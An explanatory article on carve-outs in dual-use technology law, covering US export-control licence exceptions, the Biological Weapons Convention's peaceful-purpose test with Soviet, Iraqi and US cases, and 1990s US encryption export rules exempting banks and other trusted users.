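# Exemptions for defensive and beneficial uses in dual-use technology law

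## Dual-use rules and the exemptions within them

Exploit code is a program that takes advantage of a flaw in other software. A security researcher can send it to the software's maker to prove that the flaw is real, but a criminal can use the same code to break into a hospital's network. Technology with both legitimate and harmful uses is called dual-use technology, and it includes encryption, disease-causing microbes and equipment for intercepting messages. An outright ban on such technology would also ban the work of people who defend against the harm it can do. Laws on dual-use technology therefore nearly always contain exemptions, or carve-outs, which free some uses, users or items from a rule that would otherwise cover them.

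Officials often use "dual use" more narrowly. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the US Commerce Department's export controls on commercial goods. Its glossary, BIS's *Part 772*, limits the term to items with both commercial and military or weapons-proliferation applications. Cuatrecasas' *Update of EU dual-use products and technologies list* (2025), a law firm note, gives a similar European Union definition that refers to civil and military purposes. Neither definition quite fits the criminal in the hospital's network or a husband who taps his wife's phone, so biology and surveillance law need the wider sense.

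The end user is the person or body that finally receives and uses a controlled item, not a freight forwarder or other intermediary. A licence exception is a standing permission in the US export rules to export without an individual licence if the exporter meets set conditions. Self-classification means that the regulated party decides for itself whether an exemption applies. A safe harbour is a promise that conduct meeting stated conditions will not be punished. For example, a software company may promise not to sue researchers who privately report flaws to it. The promise binds only whoever made it, so a prosecutor could still bring charges against the researcher.

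A sunset clause ends a power or an exemption on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. Rules made under a law can remain in force after the law expires. When the US Export Administration Act of 1979 expired, presidents kept the export rules in force by executive order under an emergency-powers statute, according to the Code of Federal Regulations. Congress passed a permanent replacement in 2018.

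### Export control

Export-control law forbids sending listed goods, software and technical know-how abroad without the government's permission. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces it for most commercial and dual-use items, while the State Department handles arms. Encryption shows why the law needed exemptions. The same mathematics protects military orders and bank transfers, and if the government had to approve every export of a product containing encryption, it would be licensing a large part of the computer industry.

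The system starts from BIS's Commerce Control List, which has ten categories (telecommunications and information security is one, lasers and sensors another), each divided into equipment, test and production gear, materials, software and technology. Every entry has a code and one or more reasons for control, such as national security or missile technology. An exporter finds the entry that describes the product, then checks its reasons for control against the destination on the Country Chart to see whether the product needs a licence for that country. If it does, the exporter can either apply for one, describing the deal and the end user to officials and waiting for a decision, or look for a licence exception that fits.

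BIS's *Part 740* sets out the exceptions. One covers shipments below a value limit that varies by entry, and another covers certain exports to government agencies. An exporter generally does not need approval before using an exception, but by using it certifies that its conditions are met. The exporter must also keep records of the transaction and enter the exception's code in any electronic filing the shipment requires. BIS can suspend or revoke any exception without notice, and it can order cargo already in transit to be unloaded. Devices mainly useful for secretly intercepting communications can be shipped under an exception only if they are going to a US government agency for official use.

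States negotiate much of the list, mainly through the Wassenaar Arrangement. Thirty-three countries founded it in 1996, and 42 now take part, including Russia. The states agree by consensus on common lists of arms and dual-use items, but the arrangement is not a treaty, and each state controls those items under its own law. Its founding text, the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Guidelines & Procedures, including the Initial Elements* (2011), leaves each decision to allow or refuse a transfer as the "sole responsibility" of the state concerned. One state may therefore grant a licence that another has refused. If it approves essentially the same deal within three years of the refusal, it only has to notify the others, preferably within 30 days and at most within 60.

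*A guide to the Wassenaar Arrangement*, by the advocacy group Privacy International, explains that a new entry on the common list isn't binding until states adopt it into national law, which can take a while. This matters as much for exemptions as for prohibitions. States can agree on the wording of an exemption and still apply it differently at home, as they did with the controls on hacking tools.

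Consensus also gives every member a veto. In 2025 Russia blocked several additions to the lists, but a growing number of states, along with the EU, adopted controls on the disputed items anyway, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Dual-use and arms trade controls*. The University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025* (2025) explains that the EU list that took effect that November included items on which the international regimes had failed to reach unanimity. Members can still agree on smaller matters, including removals. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) announced that the states had dropped certain temperature sensors and underwater vision and light systems, which they no longer thought militarily significant. Removing an item from the list frees it for everyone,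 so governments use exemptions when they want to free an item only for some people.

### Biology and surveillance

The main rule in biology is a criminal prohibition. The U.S. *Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act of 1989* implements the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, by making it a federal crime to develop or possess a biological agent for use as a weapon. The maximum sentence is life in prison. An exemption was unavoidable, because nobody can develop a vaccine or a diagnostic test without handling the pathogen, and the Act states that Congress did not intend to restrict peaceful research. Under the separate select agent programme, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Department of Agriculture regulate a list of especially dangerous agents. Laboratories must register, and people with access undergo background investigations. Other controls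 are only conditions of federal funding, so privately funded work may escape them, as the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2023) pointed out. The newest of these conditions, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), withdraws funding from experiments that make a pathogen more dangerous in specified ways.

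In surveillance law, the US Wiretap Act of 1968 protects private communications by forbidding both private persons and officials to intercept telephone calls and, since a 1986 amendment, electronic messages. It also forbids making or selling devices used mainly for secret interception. The Justice Department prosecutes violations, and victims can sue. Congress exempted some monitoring by telephone companies, which need it to maintain their lines and catch people stealing service. It also allowed police to intercept communications, usually with a court order, since they may need a tap to investigate crimes such as kidnapping. In 1978 it passed a separate statute, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, to govern spying on foreign powers inside the United States. The government thus enforces the prohibition and is also among the main users of its exemptions, which is only partly true in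 export control and biology.

### What an exemption can turn on

The biological weapons law exempts activities according to their purpose. The U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure* contains a second, lesser offence, with a maximum sentence of ten years, for possessing an agent of a type or in a quantity that a protective, research or other peaceful purpose does not reasonably justify. This is a purpose test, a rule under which the same act is lawful or unlawful depending on why someone does it. Such a test can cover useful work that no drafter foresaw, but a court cannot observe purpose directly. The reference to type and quantity is meant to give the court something it can measure.

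Export officials can check who a buyer is more easily than why the buyer wants an item. They can confirm, for example, that a buyer is a bank, which presumably wants encryption for banking. But an exemption based on the type of user has to define that type. For encryption products, BIS's glossary defines "financial institution" in seven sub-paragraphs, which include insurers, stockbrokers and companies that issue credit cards. Approving a user also does not guarantee how the user will use the item or who will have it later.

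The exemption for published information depends on whether the information is public, regardless of who holds it or why. US export rules exempt most technology and software that is already public, partly because a licence requirement can do little to restrict what anyone can download, and partly because a rule against publishing raises constitutional free-speech problems. The drawback is that anyone who publishes the information creates the exemption and cannot reverse it.

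Some exemptions depend on the type of activity. The 2026 pathogen policy does not prohibit purely computational research, even research that designs new forms of biological agent, unless it involves a country or body on the government's list of concern. The policy applies again if researchers propose to create the designed organism in a laboratory. BIS makes a similar distinction within a definition, without using the word "exemption". Its controls cover products that defeat encryption to extract passwords or messages, but the definition excludes functions "specially designed and limited to protect" against malicious damage or intrusion.

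Some exemptions rest on the state's own security. The interception rule, for example, allows devices to be exported for a US agency and for almost nobody else. The pathogen policy has a milder provision, which lets agency heads request a faster review of research that is critical to national security if its potential benefits exceed its risks. These cases suggest that the five bases for exemption often occur together. The interception rule limits both the user and the use, so an agency employee who used a device for private eavesdropping would meet only the first condition.

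### Who decides, when, and on what record

Two exemptions with the same wording can work very differently in practice, depending on who decides that the exemption applies, whether they decide before or after the act, what record the decision leaves, and what happens to someone who lies.

Under a US licence exception, the exporter decides whether it applies before the goods leave. Investigators can later ask to see the records of that decision. Lying is itself an offence, and wilful violations of the export rules carry up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million.

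No official decides in advance whether a scientist qualifies for the peaceful-purpose exemption in the biological weapons statute. A scientist who holds a culture for research does not have to apply for or file anything under that statute, although the select agent programme requires registration if the agent is on its list. Purpose becomes an issue only if prosecutors bring a case, and a jury then decides it from the available evidence. A false account of purpose mainly leaves the scientist exposed to the statute's existing penalty rather than adding a new one.

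Under the pathogen policy, a scientist must state in writing, before applying for federal funding, whether the proposed work falls or might fall into one of the dangerous categories. If it does or might, it goes to an independent board, which should normally give its recommendation within 90 days. Work declared clear of the categories does not go through that full review, but the funding agency looks over the declaration, and the board may audit up to 25% of such declarations each year. A laboratory that fails to recognise and report unexpected dangerous results, whether through an honest mistake or concealment, can lose its funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years.

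The answers depend on one another. Self-classification is quick and inexpensive, but deterrence then depends almost entirely on the record and the penalty, and if the record is poor, the regulator may learn of a false claim only when something goes wrong. Review before the act relies less on trusting the applicant, but it makes every honest applicant wait. How much that delay is worth depends largely on whether the harm is reversible. Delay is easier to justify for work with a virus, which can't be recovered once it escapes, than for a shipment of machine tools, where a company can be fined for shipping without a license and might even get the tools back.

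### Letting harm through and blocking useful work

Any exemption may let a harmful use through or block useful work by excluding it. Widening the exemption to cover more useful work also makes it more likely to permit harmful uses, and narrowing it does the reverse. To reduce both errors, a legislature needs better information about the user or the use, and someone has to pay to collect it.

The reception of the pathogen policy shows how hard it is to predict whether a rule will be too lax or too strict. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long favoured stricter oversight of risky pathogen research, thought the policy could prove to be either in practice, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网. SEJ's news digest *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) noted that some other supporters of tighter regulation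 worried that vague wording would complicate the rules. Vague wording can plausibly produce both errors, because a cautious laboratory may abandon a harmless project while a less scrupulous one claims that the same wording permits its work.

The American Society for Microbiology said that shutting down the broad categories of research in the policy would impede the country's response to infectious disease, in a statement that appears in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. This is a prediction from a body whose members depend on the grants in question, but some firmer evidence supports it. 虎嗅网 reported that funding agencies had already suspended 40 projects in 2025 under an earlier presidential order, and that about half of them concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and responds to treatment. However, the policy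 does not prohibit the development of medical countermeasures against bioterrorism. How much research this protects will depend on whether reviewers count early experiments, done years before there is any product, as part of that development.

The two errors also differ in who notices them. A break-in at a hospital has victims and makes the news, while a treatment that nobody developed leaves no identifiable patient to complain. A visible disaster is therefore likely to create pressure for narrower exemptions, whichever error does more harm. The reverse holds for secret surveillance, because the people whose messages an agency wrongly reads seldom find out, while the agency can point to the investigations it would lose if the exemption were narrower.

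## Exemptions by purpose in the ban on biological weapons

US law took its peaceful-purpose exemption from Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975. Almost every country has joined. The U.S. State Department (2025), in its annual report on arms-control compliance, counted 186 member states at the end of 2024.

In the first of Article I's two short paragraphs, each state promises "never in any circumstances" to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain certain agents. The quoted words rule out exceptions for war or retaliation. This mattered because several governments had reserved a right to retaliate in kind when they joined the Geneva Protocol of 1925, the older treaty against using such weapons. The listed activities do not include research, so a state may study a pathogen until the work amounts to development.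 The treaty does not define when research becomes development.

The ban covers microbes, other biological agents and toxins (poisons that living things make), "whatever their origin or method of production", so synthesised toxins are included. But it covers them only when they are "of types and in quantities" that have no prophylactic, protective or other peaceful justification. A vaccine laboratory needs a little anthrax, for example, but would find it hard to justify holding a tonne. A strain bred to resist every antibiotic would be hard to justify in any quantity.

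"Prophylactic" refers to medical work such as vaccination, diagnosis and treatment. "Protective" refers to equipment such as masks, air filters, detectors and decontamination gear, and the negotiators did not mean it to cover a stockpile for deterring an enemy. They left "other peaceful purposes" undefined, but the phrase presumably covers ordinary science and industry, including bacterial insecticides used on crops.

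The second paragraph bans weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use such agents "for hostile purposes or in armed conflict". It has no exemption for protective work or small quantities. Purpose still matters because the ban covers only items "designed" for such use, but the treaty does not specify whose purpose counts if a government copies an enemy's weapon to study it.

### Why the drafters chose a purpose test

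Britain's draft treaty of 1969 defined the forbidden agents by whether their type and quantity had a peaceful justification, a test that arms-control lawyers call the general purpose criterion. Britain chose this test over a list of forbidden organisms because anthrax and plague occur in nature, and doctors and vets have to handle them. A list that banned them outright would have stopped vaccine work, and one with exceptions for that work would have needed a purpose test anyway. A list would also have covered only the agents known in 1972, before scientists could move genes between organisms.

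It also suited the United States, which had already given up its biological weapons and kept its defensive research. President Nixon ended the offensive programme on 25 November 1969 after a policy review, as NTI's *United States Biological Overview* recounts, and extended the decision to toxins the following February. His written order confined the work to defensive research and development, such as immunisation, but did not rule out research into the offensive aspects of biological agents where that was necessary to determine what defences the country needed. This wording is broader than the treaty's, and US officials relied on similar reasoning decades later.

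The government did not fully carry out even the simple part of the order, which was to destroy the stocks. In 1975 a Senate committee learned that a CIA scientist had kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin in a laboratory storeroom, where nobody outside the agency could have noticed it.

### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union, one of the treaty's three sponsors, enlarged its offensive programme after signing. In 1973 its leaders ordered a new effort based on molecular biology, and within about a year they set up Biopreparat, nominally a civilian organisation for making vaccines and other medical products, some of which it did make. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who emigrated to the United States in 1992, said that it employed more than 30,000 people at its height and that the whole programme, including military laboratories, employed about 60,000. He had earlier run a plant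 at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, which made pesticides as a cover. By his account, the plant could have produced about 300 tonnes of anthrax in under a year if war came. These figures come from one insider, but later histories broadly support his account of the programme's size.

Protective work also provided cover for the Soviet weapons programme. The Soviet Union had a real defensive programme, known as Problem 5, which included institutes that monitored plague and other natural outbreaks. These institutes collected dangerous strains for public health, and some of those strains went to the weapons laboratories. A visitor to one of the institutes could have seen all of its work without learning that the weapons programme existed.

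Outsiders had an early hint in April 1979, when anthrax killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk, downwind of a military laboratory. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some respected Western scientists found this plausible. The breakthrough came in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. The British and American governments pressed Mikhail Gorbachev in private, and in January 1991 their experts visited four Biopreparat sites. They saw chambers for testing how germs spread through the air, which their hosts said were for defence.

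President Yeltsin confirmed in April 1992 that the offensive programme had existed. Russia, Britain and the United States agreed that September on further visits, but the arrangement broke down within a few years, before any foreign inspector had entered the main military laboratories. The programme had run for almost two decades while the treaty plainly forbade it. People who had worked in the programme did far more to expose it than anything done under the treaty.

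### The American projects of 2001

On 4 September 2001, *The New York Times* revealed three secret US projects. The journalists, Judith Miller, Stephen Engelberg and William Broad, described the projects further in their book *Germs*. According to MDWiki's *Project Jefferson*, the article and the book are the only detailed public sources, so the evidence is thin and depends heavily on what officials chose to tell three reporters.

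In Clear Vision, the CIA built and tested a copy of a small Soviet germ bomb because it feared that such bombs were for sale abroad. Officials said the copy had no fuse and the tests used no live pathogen. In Bacchus, a Pentagon agency assembled a small germ factory in Nevada from equipment anyone could buy, to find out whether terrorists could do the same unnoticed. The agency used the factory to make a harmless relative of anthrax. In Jefferson, the Defense Intelligence Agency planned to recreate an anthrax strain that Russian scientists had genetically altered. The scientists had reported that the strain could overcome the Russian vaccine in hamsters, and the Americans wanted to know whether it would also overcome the American vaccine.

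The government argued that all three projects were protective. Testing a vaccine against a new strain requires having the strain, but only in very small amounts. Pentagon lawyers reviewed Jefferson and concluded that it complied with the treaty, according to MDWiki. For Clear Vision, officials could also argue that the CIA's copy of a bomb was a model because it had no fuse, and that the agency had designed it for study rather than hostile use.

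Some officials in the Clinton administration had nevertheless worried that Clear Vision broke the treaty. The first paragraph of Article I, which covers agents, exempts protective work, but the second, which covers bombs, does not. On this reading, Soviet engineers had designed the device for war, and copying it for a different reason did not change the design. Critics also objected that the United States had left the projects out of its annual declarations of defensive work to other treaty members. If Iran had secretly built a germ bomb and a small germ factory, Washington would hardly have accepted that they were for defence.

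*United States biodefense, international law, and the problem of intent* places the difficulty in what officials call threat assessment, work that explores what an attacker could do. It contrasts this with detectors, filters and training for emergency crews, which are clearly benign, and describes a "wide" gray area between permitted and prohibited work. Threat assessment has no obvious limit as a justification, because any weapon an enemy might build becomes a reason to build a specimen, and the specimen may alarm the enemy into doing the same.

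Bacchus seems the easiest of the three projects to defend because it made only a harmless microbe. The case for Jefferson depended on the quantity of the strain and on keeping it secure. Clear Vision was the hardest to reconcile with the treaty's text, and no court or treaty body ever ruled on it.

### From treaty exemption to criminal offence

A treaty binds states, so each member also needs a domestic law against private weapon makers. The US statute of 1989 made it a crime to possess an agent for use as a weapon, so prosecutors could do little about someone who had a dangerous culture unless they could prove he planned to use it that way. In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio laboratory technician with white-supremacist connections, ordered plague bacteria by mail. Prosecutors could not charge him simply for having the bacteria, so they convicted him of fraud for misleading the supplier.

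Congress closed this gap in October 2001, during the anthrax letter attacks, when the USA PATRIOT Act added the lesser offence in section 175(b) of Title 18. The offence resembles Article I but is stricter. The treaty refers to types *and* quantities without a peaceful justification, whereas the statute covers an agent of a type *or* in a quantity that is not "reasonably justified", under the circumstances, by a peaceful purpose, so either one can be enough for a conviction. Congress also added "bona fide research" to the acceptable purposes, which reassured scientists but lets a jury ask whether the research is genuine. The offence does not cover agents that remain in their natural surroundings, so it does not apply to a gardener who grows a castor-oil plant, even though the seeds contain the poison ricin.

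A prosecutor must prove that the defendant knowingly possessed a biological agent, toxin or delivery system, and that its type or quantity had no reasonable peaceful justification in the circumstances. The prosecutor does not have to prove that the defendant planned to hurt anyone. Because the lack of justification is an element of the offence, the prosecutor must prove it beyond reasonable doubt, and the defendant does not have to prove an innocent purpose. In practice, however, someone found with a toxin and no explanation for it has a weak defence.

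Roger Bergendorff, an unemployed graphic artist, fell seriously ill in a Las Vegas motel in February 2008. His room contained about four grams of crude ricin, castor beans and a book of instructions. He told investigators that he had thought about harming people who had angered him but had never acted on it. Proving that he planned to use the ricin as a weapon would have been difficult. Prosecutors charged him with possessing a toxin and with firearms offences. He pleaded guilty and received three and a half years in prison. No jury had to decide what would have justified possessing the ricin, but the type of substance and the fact that he kept it in a motel room would have made his possession hard to justify.

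People with peaceful purposes can still be investigated and prosecuted, as happened to Steven Kurtz, an art professor in Buffalo who grew harmless bacteria at home for exhibitions about biotechnology. In 2004, emergency workers responding to his wife's death noticed his laboratory equipment, and federal agents began investigating him under the biological weapons statute. Prosecutors eventually charged him only with mail and wire fraud over how he had obtained the bacteria, and a judge dismissed the case in 2008.

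Lists can fail in a way that purpose tests do not, because an agent can be left out by mistake. A separate offence, section 175b, punishes people who hold listed agents without registering. In 2018 a federal judge in Georgia dismissed such a charge against William Gibbs, who was accused of possessing ricin, because a drafting mistake had left ricin outside the list. Congress corrected the mistake the following year.

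### Checking a state's purpose

The Biological Weapons Convention created no inspectorate, and no one can investigate a member state as police can investigate a private suspect, by searching the home, seizing notebooks and questioning colleagues. A member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may hold a veto. Russia did so in 2022, alleging that the United States was running military biological work in Ukrainian laboratories. Only Russia and China voted for an investigation. The United States and Ukraine said that the laboratories did public-health work, and the procedure offered no agreed way to settle the dispute on site.

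Members of the convention agreed in 1986 to declare certain facilities and activities to one another, as FAS notes, and later expanded the scheme to cover defensive programmes. The declarations are only a political commitment, and no one audits them. Just over 110 states submitted one in 2024, according to the State Department, which was a record, but about two-fifths of members did not. A state risks little by making a false declaration, and the promises that governments make when they buy spyware have the same weakness.

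The most serious attempt to add verification to the treaty began in 1991, when members asked a group of experts to study possible measures. Negotiations on a binding protocol followed in 1995. By the spring of 2001 the chairman had produced a text that would have required states to declare their defensive programmes and most relevant laboratories, allowed visits to randomly chosen sites, and let a member request an investigation of a suspected breach. The United States rejected it in July, and the talks collapsed. American officials argued that inspectors would probably miss a hidden programme, because the same fermenter can make a vaccine or a weapon, and that visits could expose companies' trade secrets and the weak points of US defences. The *Times* article about the secret projects appeared six weeks later, and critics thought it suggested another reason for the rejection.

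The American objection was partly right. A visitor cannot see purpose, and the Soviet hosts in 1991 had an innocent explanation for everything. But Iraq's experience suggests that determined inspectors can use the words "types and in quantities". After the Gulf War of 1991, the Security Council gave UN inspectors sweeping powers in Iraq, and they found that it had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, a nutrient for growing bacteria, although its hospitals needed less than 200 kilograms a year. Some 17 tonnes were missing. Iraq could not explain the difference, and in July 1995 it admitted that it had run an offensive programme and produced agents such as anthrax in bulk. It denied having put them into weapons until August, when Hussein Kamel, who had overseen the programme, defected. The inspectors had shown that the stated purpose could not account for the quantity, without having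 to prove intent.

They could do this because Iraq had lost a war and they had access to suppliers' records. Few states would accept such terms voluntarily. The method also works better for tonnes of material than for a few vials of an engineered strain, which advances in biology have made a larger part of the concern.

The purpose test has survived, probably because every government gains something from it. It covers organisms that no one had imagined in 1972, so members have not had to renegotiate the treaty each time the science advanced. It also lets every state keep its vaccines and biodefence, and judge its own programme in the first instance. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of reports from the negotiations in Geneva, gives the treaty a major share of the credit for keeping biological weapons from becoming widespread. That is plausible but hard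 to prove, since such weapons are also unreliable on a battlefield. In their introduction to a report for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US security think tank, Paxton and Yassif stress that without monitoring it remains very difficult to know what states are doing and whether their purpose is legitimate.

### Accusations and talks in 2025 and 2026

The State Department's 2025 report shows how governments judge purpose without inspections. It accuses Russia and North Korea outright of running offensive programmes in breach of the treaty. It says Russia absorbed the Soviet programme and never dismantled it, and that the defence ministry has been renovating a laboratory at Sergiyev Posad where Soviet scientists worked on turning viruses into weapons. Russia has repeatedly stated in its declarations that it has "nothing new to declare". The renovation and these statements are suspicious given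 that history, but the unclassified report offers little evidence that would distinguish a modern weapons laboratory from a defensive one.

The department is more cautious in its assessment of China. It says that Chinese military medical institutions have done toxin research with possible weapons applications, which "raises concerns", and that China's declarations omit work on marine toxins.

The finding on Iran reveals the most about the purpose test. The department believes that Iran could turn legitimate health and defence research into a capacity to make lethal agents if its leaders asked for it, but does not know whether they have ordered anyone to keep that option open. It admits that it has trouble distinguishing Iran's permitted work from work the treaty would prohibit. If the leaders have not yet decided what the research is for, even full access to the laboratories might not settle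 whether it is lawful.

The US government has since called for stronger enforcement. President Trump told the UN in September 2025 that he wanted an AI system to verify the treaty. In March 2026, DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, told senators that the State Department was trying to put this into practice "in the very near term" (*Arms Control and Transforming International Security Functions at the State Department*, 2026). Software could plausibly compare declarations with trade records, scientific papers and satellite images, much as the inspectors in Iraq compared imports with hospital needs. But it would still depend on what states disclose, and someone would have to visit the sites it flagged. The International Science Council's *Strengthening Compliance and Verification under the Biological Weapons Convention* (2025) recommends combining remote surveillance with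 "proportionate on-site measures", along with an appeals process for states that dispute a finding.

Existing channels help little even when something visibly goes wrong. In October 2026 the United States complained that Russia had disclosed almost nothing about the death of a worker from a Siberian plague research centre, according to Political Wire's *U.S. Escalates Pressure On Russia Over Siberia Lab Death* (2026), which quotes *The Wall Street Journal*. The United States cited Russia's international health obligations. Plague occurs naturally in parts of Siberia, so a centre there has an obvious peaceful reason to study it, and the death alone is not evidence of a weapons programme.

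Treaty members have been negotiating since 2022 in a working group that decides by consensus. CBW Events reported that by the end of the group's August 2026 session they had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5% of a draft report. Russia and Iran had raised the main objections in recent sessions, and the United States questioned wording on whether verification measures might be legally binding. Most of the agreed text on verification only sets out what a further working group would discuss, so inspections would not begin soon even if the negotiations succeeded. The group scheduled its last session for 7 to 11 December 2026. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the conference that created the group, warned in August that without an agreement the whole process "risks imploding".

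## Exemptions by user in encryption export rules

In the 1990s, US officials limited the strength of exported encryption and then exempted groups of buyers they trusted, beginning with banks. They did not try to judge why each foreign customer wanted encryption.

Until the end of 1996, the State Department controlled exports of strong encryption as a munition. Under a 1992 arrangement between the software industry and the government, companies could export mass-produced programs fairly easily if the programs' secret keys were no longer than 40 bits. Netscape and Microsoft therefore made two versions of their web browsers, one with strong encryption for the United States and Canada and a weak "export-grade" one for everyone else.

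### What 40, 56 and 128 bits mean

An encryption key is a string of binary digits, or bits. Someone who intercepts a message can try one key after another until the message becomes readable. A key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work. On average, the attacker finds the key after trying half of the possible values.

Early in 1997, Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, used about 250 computers to find a 40-bit key in three and a half hours (McKay, 1997, *Fortify for Netscape*). The table shows how long the same computers would have needed for longer keys, on the simplifying assumption that they could try every 40-bit key in three and a half hours.

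| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | about 1.1 trillion | 3.5 hours |
| 56 bits | about 72 quadrillion | about 26 years |
| 128 bits | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | about 1.2 × 10²³ years |

The 56-bit key takes 2¹⁶, or 65,536, times as long to break as the 40-bit key. That would stop a thief with 250 computers, but not someone with many more. In June 1997 volunteers using spare time on tens of thousands of computers found a 56-bit key after about four months. A year later the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, did it in under three days with a purpose-built machine that cost less than $250,000. For a 128-bit key, the time in the last row is about nine trillion times the age of the universe, and an attacker with a million times Goldberg's computing power would still need about nine million times the age of the universe.

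Export browsers could use the same cipher (the procedure that scrambles the data) as the American version, but they kept only 40 bits of the key secret and filled in the rest with material that anyone on the line could read. This stopped casual eavesdroppers. Intelligence agencies could presumably still read the traffic easily, which was probably why the government accepted 40 bits.

### Stronger encryption in return for a promise

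In November 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the State Department's munitions list to the Commerce Department's control list. The Bureau of Export Administration (BIS since 2002) set out the new terms in *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996), which took effect on 30 December. Exporters still needed a licence for every country except Canada, unless an exception applied. Mass-market software with 40-bit keys could be released from the special encryption controls after a single review, which might take only seven days.

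The rule also let companies export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to build or sell products with key recovery. Key recovery lets officials with legal authority read encrypted data without the user's cooperation or knowledge, usually because an approved third party, or sometimes the company itself, holds what is needed to decrypt it. Companies could export products that already had key recovery, whatever their encryption strength, to any country except Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria.

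A manufacturer that wanted the 56-bit exemption sent the bureau its product for review, along with a business plan for developing or marketing key recovery. The bureau judged the company's good faith by such things as its research budget and how soon it would name someone to hold the keys. The company had to renew the exemption every six months, and could do so only if it had met the milestones in its plan. The bureau later estimated that a plan took 40 hours to prepare and each progress report took eight.

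According to the Commerce Department's annual report on the controls for 1997, *Encryption*, forty companies had submitted plans, and the bureau had approved 32 and rejected none. Only eight had asked for a review of a key-recovery product, and four of those products had passed. These figures cover less than a year, so some companies may still have been developing products in earnest. But companies had also told the department that nobody wanted to buy key recovery. A foreign customer had little reason to choose a product that let the US government read encrypted data when other products did not.

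The government stopped requiring the plans and progress reports at the end of 1998, just as the two-year period was due to expire. The exemption had depended on sellers' promises about what they would do later, but companies could now go on exporting 56-bit products without keeping those promises.

### How the bank exemption worked

Banks got better terms in May 1997, when the Commerce Department announced that it would allow the strongest available encryption for online banking, with no key-recovery condition. On 10 June, Microsoft received a licence to provide 128-bit encryption between banks worldwide and their customers (Microsoft, 1997). Until then, the limit for financial data had been 64 bits.

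Bank customers used ordinary browsers, and Microsoft could not give strong encryption to every foreigner with a bank account without giving it to almost everyone. It also could not easily check each customer. Server-Gated Cryptography solved this by including strong encryption in every export browser but leaving it switched off until an approved website switched it on.

It relied on certificates, the small files that websites already used to prove their identity. A company called a certification authority checks who runs a site and signs its certificate, and browsers accept certificates from authorities on a built-in list. The government approved a few authorities to issue a special kind of certificate to banks. The process went as follows:

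1. A bank applied to an approved authority, such as the American company VeriSign, and installed the special certificate on its web server.
2. A customer abroad opened the bank's site in an export browser, and the server sent the certificate while the two computers were setting up the connection.
3. The browser checked whether the certificate was of the special kind and came from an approved authority.
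4. If so, it switched on 128-bit encryption for that session. If not, the connection generally used 40 bits.

The customer did not have to install or prove anything. The same browser went back to weak encryption when the customer moved to a newspaper's website. According to the University of Cambridge's *Server Gated Cryptography*, a guide for website operators, the special certificates differed from ordinary ones by only a few bits but typically cost much more.

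### Why officials trusted banks

The government's official reason for exempting banks was that they already had to keep transaction records and had consistently given investigators access when the law required it. Key recovery was meant to let police read messages between two people who would not cooperate. A bank has to decrypt a customer's payment instruction to carry it out, so police can get the contents from the bank. Strong encryption of payment instructions in transit therefore did little to hinder investigators. It probably hindered intelligence agencies more, because they would rather read foreign payments without asking a foreign bank.

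The same reasoning explains the limits in the Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items* (September 1998). The rule allowed exporters to send general-purpose encryption of any key length to banks and other financial institutions in listed countries without individual licences. These institutions could use it for their own financial business and for dealing with customers, but not to carry messages between customers, which might have nothing to do with the bank's records.

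The September rule also exempted software that could only handle payments. A program that accepts only an account number, an amount and a few other fixed entries is of little use for planning a crime, so officials cared less about who had it. Exporters could send payment software to any buyer outside the seven excluded countries, but they could send general-purpose software only to trusted institutions in the listed countries.

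A committee from five departments drew up the list of 45 countries. RFE/RL, a US-funded broadcaster, reported in November 1998 that one of the committee's main criteria was whether a country took an active part in laws and treaties against money laundering. The criterion made sense because a bank's records are useful to investigators only if its government makes it keep them and hand them over. Hungary and Poland were the only countries on the list from central and eastern Europe. The exemption still covered the world's 100 largest banks and almost 70% of all financial institutions, according to the department's report for 1998, also titled *Encryption*.

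### Merchants, insurers and hospitals

Other businesses had good reasons to want the same treatment. People buying plane tickets online also send card numbers, and hospital records are at least as private as bank statements. On 31 December 1998, the Bureau of Export Administration widened the exemption in a second rule, *Encryption Items* (1998). It also grouped most of the special arrangements into a new licence exception called ENC, which remains the main one for encryption.

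The rule added insurers to the definition of a financial institution. Health and medical organizations in the listed countries could receive encryption of any strength, but the rule left out foreign military medical services and foreign biochemical and pharmaceutical manufacturers. The bureau gave no reason for excluding the manufacturers, though it may have been worried about biological and chemical weapons. Foreign subsidiaries of American companies could use strong encryption internally everywhere except the seven excluded countries.

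Online merchants were harder to define than banks, which usually have a licence and a regulator. Almost anyone can set up a shop on the internet, so the rule described the permitted activity in detail. A merchant could use strong encryption to take orders and payments, send invoices, or sell airline tickets, but not for general messaging, joint research or remote computing. Government bodies and the parts of companies that made or distributed munitions did not qualify.

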